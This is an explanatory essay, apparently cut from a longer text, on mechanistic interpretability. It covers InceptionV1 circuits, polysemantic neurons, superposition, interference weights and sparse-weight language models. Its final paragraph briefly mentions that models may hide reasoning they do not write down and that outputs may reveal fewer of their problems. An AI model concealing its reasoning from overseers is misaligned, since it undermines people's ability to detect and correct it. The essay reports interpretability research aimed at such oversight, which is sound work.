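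Artificial images are also harder to make for heads than for curves, although Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog from different angles. They say that arguments from circuits are still easy to apply at this level. These arguments are somewhat circular, because if we use the neurons' names to read the weights, the weights are not fully independent evidence for the names. They are still some evidence, because a wrongly named neuron would be unlikely to have weights that put the head on the correct side of the neck.

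A stronger test is to change the network. In one such test, reported in Olah's slides, the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. This supports the claim that the neuron affects the network's final answers, and does so for right-facing animals, as its name predicts. It also suggests that the more direct routes cannot fully make up for the loss.

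The slides report this outcome in one line, without error rates. The case would be stronger with a count of how many right-facing animals the network got wrong, its results on left-facing ones, and the effect of removing an unrelated neuron. More importantly, removing a neuron tests what it does for later layers, not how earlier layers build it, so the test provides little evidence about the mutual inhibition or the placement of the head. Testing those would require editing individual weights. For example, setting the inhibitory weights between the pathways to zero should make a neuron like 4b:418 respond more strongly when both directions are active at once.

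*Zoom In* promised an in-depth analysis of the dog-head circuit, including tests that edited its weights, but this never appeared in the series. Distill lists nine articles in the series, two of them on curve detectors and their circuit, and none on dog heads. The equivariance article mentions the dog-head circuit only briefly, noting that its weights flip between left and right. The dog-head circuit therefore lacks evidence comparable to the blind labelling or the handmade network that support the curve circuit.

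Work with sparse autoencoders offers a partial parallel. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained them on layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals. Both lead to a single feature in mixed4c for animal faces, which leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

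This is again a union over left and right, but it covers animals in general and occurs one layer after the union in 4b:418. Bozoukov inferred the connections by removing the activity most closely related to a feature, finding which activity in the next layer changed most, and matching that to the most similar feature there, rather than by reading stored weights. This shows that one feature influences another, but not whether left and right inhibit each other or where the animal has to be.

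### The car detector

The car circuit starts with a different task, combining the parts of one object. Neuron 4c:447 detects cars, and the diagram in *Zoom In* shows three inputs to it from the previous layer: 4b:237, 4b:491 and 4b:373. When OpenAI announced Microscope, an online collection of pictures of the neurons in well-known vision networks, it said that 4b:237 detects windows and 4b:373 detects wheels. It gave this as an example of a claim that others could check by looking up the neurons. The third input, 4b:491, must be the car-body detector, because CeSIA's *Observational Methods*, a textbook chapter that reproduces the diagram, describes the three inputs as windows, car bodies and wheels.

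The car neuron responds to car windows at the top of its convolutional window and wheels at the bottom. As a made-up example, suppose car windows have a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels have the reverse, and the constant is −1. A car with windows above wheels gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Windows alone at the top give 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron requires both parts, like a logical AND. Wheels above windows give −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with weights of +1 everywhere would instead detect a jumble of car parts, responding to wheels above windows as strongly as to a real car.

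After Olah showed this circuit in his recorded talk, an audience member asked about the pictures that stand for the neurons. Olah replied that the weights, not the pictures, define the car detector in terms of windows, wheels and a car body. He added that anyone who doubts those three features can look at how the network builds them, and so on back to the image, though this is "a lot of work". The team did that work for the curve detectors, but the published account of the car detector goes back only one layer.

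### Cars among the dog neurons

The clean car detector in mixed4c, 4c:447, connects to several neurons in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another clean car detector. The diagram in *Zoom In* shows three of them, 4d:417, 4d:277 and 4d:241. These neurons respond to cars as well as dogs, so the information that the image contains a car is spread across them.

Here, as in the dog-head union, a neuron has positive weights from two detectors. But the dog-head detectors respond to left-facing and right-facing views of the same kind of thing, whereas dogs and cars are unrelated. The essay's glossary treats a polysemantic neuron as a special case of a neuron that responds to several things, and a person has to judge whether those things belong together.

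Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". In the car circuit, the network separates cars from everything else, then mixes them with dogs again in the next layer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation, that the network could not help mixing cars and dogs because the steps for detecting them were deeply intertwined.

*Zoom In* calls this sharing of neurons between features superposition and suggests that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can accurately recover the dog feature, so cars don't need a neuron of their own. For example, two neurons could each respond to a different breed of dog, and a car could activate both. A later layer could then recover the car as $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and the first breed as $\max(0, a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the first and second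 neurons.

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | Car signal | First-breed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second breed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both breeds together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two neurons now represent three features, but two dogs of different breeds produce the same activations as a car (last row). The arrangement is useful only if such combinations are rare.

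Olah and colleagues believe the network mixes cars with dogs because this saves neurons, but they didn't measure whether it does. The circuit shows that the way the network detects cars didn't force the mixing, but it doesn't show that the mixing helps. Training might leave the two mixed simply because this does little harm. One could test the neuron-saving explanation by cutting the weights from 4c:447 to the dog neurons. If the network uses those weights to carry information about cars, it should become worse at recognizing cars, while its recognition of dogs should change little.

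### Patterns that recur across circuits

Olah and colleagues present equivariance, union over cases and superposition as circuit motifs. The term comes from systems biology, where a motif is a small pattern of connections that recurs throughout a large network, such as the network of genes that regulate one another. Understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it. The researchers think motifs may matter more than individual circuits in the long run.

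The union pattern also occurs well outside the dog neurons, as in the complex Gabor neurons and the boundary detector 3b:345, each of which combines two opposite cases. The equivariance article describes an even closer match between two circuits with unrelated subjects. One combines two general textures into a family of high-low frequency detectors with different orientations. The other combines colour-contrast detectors with different orientations into neurons that respond to one colour surrounded by another. According to Olah and colleagues, the weights form the same pattern in both circuits, with inputs and outputs swapped.

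Researchers found these examples by eye, in circuits they had chosen to study, so it is unclear how much of the network the examples cover. Biologists can search for motifs systematically because most pairs of genes have no connection, which makes a repeated arrangement of connections stand out. In a network like InceptionV1, a neuron typically has a nonzero weight from nearly every input channel, so almost any arrangement of connections is present everywhere. Olah's slides list as an open question whether a similar search is possible for such networks.

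## What happens when neurons have several meanings and small weights matter

The curve, dog-head and car circuits consist mostly of neurons whose meaning a person can name, joined by weights large enough to stand out. There are three reasons to doubt that the rest of InceptionV1 can be read the same way: some of the network's neurons have several unrelated meanings, most of its weights are small, and the researchers chose which circuits to publish.

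### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron doesn't seem to detect a subtle property they share. Olah and colleagues call polysemantic neurons like this one "a major challenge for the circuits agenda".

If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. When that weight is strongly positive, only one of the 25 pairs may be useful to the network and the other 24 may be side effects, but we can't tell from the weight alone which pair is useful. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible readings. This problem occurs in the car circuit at mixed4d, where the network spreads the car feature over dog neurons.

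Olah and colleagues replied that researchers could still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its circuits "to some extent". They hoped for a better solution, either "unfolding" a network into features with one meaning each or training networks without polysemantic neurons, and researchers have since tried both.

### The long tail of small weights

Circuit diagrams leave out the many small weights, and Voss and colleagues could not say in *Visualizing Weights* how much those matter.

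Individually small weights can matter a lot together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a neuron has 6,250 incoming weights, of which ten are 1 and the other 6,240 are 0.02 in size, and every input is 1. The ten large weights contribute 10. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically add or subtract about 1.6. If they all have the same sign, they contribute 124.8 in size, far more than the large weights. Small weights could line up like this when the network spreads a feature thinly over many neurons, and Voss and colleagues suspect that polysemantic neurons make the small weights important.

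The best reply is the handwritten curve network, which detected clean curves without the long tail but was less robust than the original on colours and textures. Voss and colleagues also hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would remove the problem, but they considered it speculative whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

### How the researchers chose the examples

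In 2020, Olah counted about 3,000 well-understood neurons out of 10,000, but the share differs greatly between layers. The five early layers have 1,056 neurons, of which 80 percent, or about 845, are well understood. The remaining 2,150 or so are in later layers, where they make up 24 percent of nearly 9,000 neurons. If they are scattered at random, only about 6 percent of the connections between later-layer neurons join two that are well understood.

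Olah and colleagues reply that thousands of hours of studying neurons convinced them that the typical neuron, or some other direction in its layer, is understandable. Their opinion is informed, but people who spend their time on neurons they can understand may overestimate how common those neurons are. Researchers could give a stronger reply by drawing weights at random and counting how many pass a test fixed in advance.

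### Replacing neurons with learned features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at the unfolding that Olah and colleagues hoped for. Gorton trained them on the five early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations $x$ at one image position as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. Gorton's autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the activations they rewrote had neurons, which leaves room to separate meanings that share a neuron.

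Some curve features fill the gaps in the original family. Gorton tested them with the same kind of artificial curves that the OpenAI team had used on the neurons. Other features separate the meanings of a single neuron. For example, neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder replaces it with two features at the same orientation, a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector.

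The case of neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, is less clear. It splits mainly into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responds to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger, as expected if the network represents two separate curves. However, a stronger penalty also pushes the autoencoder towards this kind of result.

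Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic count, so they don't remove the selection problem. They also concern only what the features respond to. A circuit needs readable weights between features as well, and better features don't guarantee those.

### Interference weights

When features share neurons, the weights between them partly reflect the sharing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, study this in very small networks. The networks compress a list of features $x$ into fewer neurons with a table of weights $W$ and then recover the list with the same table transposed:

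$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

The weights that connect the features going in to the features coming out are therefore $W^{T}W$. For a minimal case, let three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart and $b = 0$. Then

$$W^{T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task is only to pass each feature through unchanged, which requires ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The −0.5 entries are interference weights. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative values and the output is correct. If two are active, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. A network can still perform well despite this error if the features rarely occur together.

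Someone who read this table as a circuit would see three features that inhibit one another, much as the left-facing and right-facing dog heads do. They might look for a reason for the inhibition, although there is none in the task.

Olah, Turner and Conerly found one way to tell the two kinds of weight apart, by training two networks from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more elaborate version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. A more direct test is to remove each weight and see whether the network's errors increase, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, and ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs.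 Olah, Turner and Conerly think interference "may be the fundamental bottleneck" for describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining one output at a time. They ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives firmer evidence from a trained transformer. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the model's ordinary neurons with learned features and wrote out every connection among text fragments, positions, features and predictions. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample of the weights, measured whether it made those predictions better or worse.

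Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. This worked far better than removing the smallest weights. Most weights in this model therefore hardly matter, but size is a poor guide to which ones do. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by just under 0.1 and would still leave about 50 million weights for a person to read in a one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem is the choice of features and that the same model might look much simpler with different ones.

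The harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two nodes with obvious names, so naming every node correctly is not enough to make the weights readable.

### Reading weights between learned features

Researchers have nevertheless tried to read such weights in larger models, usually with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what a block of neurons computes from its input instead of copying the activations. Each of its features has a vector $e$ for what it reads and a vector $d$ for what it writes. The effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

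$$\text{effect} = a_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on a particular input. The product in brackets is the same for every input, so it acts as the weight between the two features.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used these weights to describe features in the language models GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others. WeightLens collects the text fragments with unusually strong connections to a feature, either directly or through earlier features. It then runs the model to reject false candidates, keeping only the fragments that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, the descriptions matched or beat those from methods that use large datasets and a second language model. For features that depend on context,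 descriptions based on weights alone could be misleading, and the team used a separate method based on actual inputs.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) applied transcoders to three vision transformers. They found large weights between features that rarely occur together and treated these weights as interference. To correct for it, they multiplied each weight by the fraction of cases in which both features were active. To test the corrected weights, they chose the ten features with the strongest weights in the circuit for a class, fixed each at its average value, and measured the model's accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

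| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Highest adjusted weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The raw weights identify features that matter somewhat more than random ones, and the adjusted weights do much better. But the advantage is small for DINO, and removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so differences of that size may be noise. The adjustment also depends on a collection of images, so a circuit built this way is no longer based on the weights alone.

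### Cleaner neurons from better architectures

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original curve circuits, now disputes the need to replace neurons at all. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons. On this view, flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

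If that holds up, it largely answers the objection about 25 connections, at least for newer networks. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its main figure describes neurons, not the weights between them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) describes a companion post from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that weak activations matter little. The same commentary points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can tell whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

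### Training networks with few weights

Another approach is to train a network with few connections, so that less of its computation is hidden. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

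The team at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could do it, with every other component fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Removing only a circuit's components made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

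The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. There, that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine of them.

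A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text:

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{\text{number of text fragments}}$$

Two open brackets make up 0.2 of a list of ten fragments but only 0.05 of a list of 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. The team therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted an error that nobody had built into the task. However, the circuit is hard to isolate, because its components, including some that the simplified account leaves out, have 1,500 connections to the rest of the network.

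The three circuits that the team interpreted by hand were not typical, since the team chose them because they looked simple. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also cites a replication by Drori, who found that small, readable circuits in such models can misrepresent what the model computes.

With the total number of parameters fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and they doubt that sparse models like these will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

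They therefore tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't give a readable circuit for the dense model.

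### Testing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights at random from sparse and dense language models instead of choosing circuits. They asked whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters. Their program removes one weight, finds the places in a text where the predictions change most, and has a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as Python code. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the best rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

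To score a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss. Suppose the loss is 2.340 with the weight, 2.344 without it, and 2.341 when the weight acts only where the rule applies. Recovery is then 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75. The program also measures recovery when the weight acts only where the rule does not apply. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text and recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, and its opposite recovers at most 25 percent. For the strictest measure, the average score must also hold up across ten new samples of text.

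| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match the strict figures of 9.6 and 15.0 percent. By either set of figures, most of the surviving weights fail. The gap between sparse and dense models is still large, and the ranking was the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed reliably.

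The test is too strict because its rules can refer only to nearby text, so a weight that depends on meaning or distant context will fail even if it has a clear role. It is also too lenient, because a weight can pass with a rule that predicts when it matters but doesn't explain what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that the nine nonzero inputs to a neuron for numbers had separate rules, such as one for single digits and another for two-digit numbers, and calling the neuron a number detector would miss those differences.

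### A change of priorities

Some of the groups that pursued full explanations have since changed goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misaligned behaviour and a concern that, as models become more capable, their outputs and written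 reasoning will reveal fewer of their problems.
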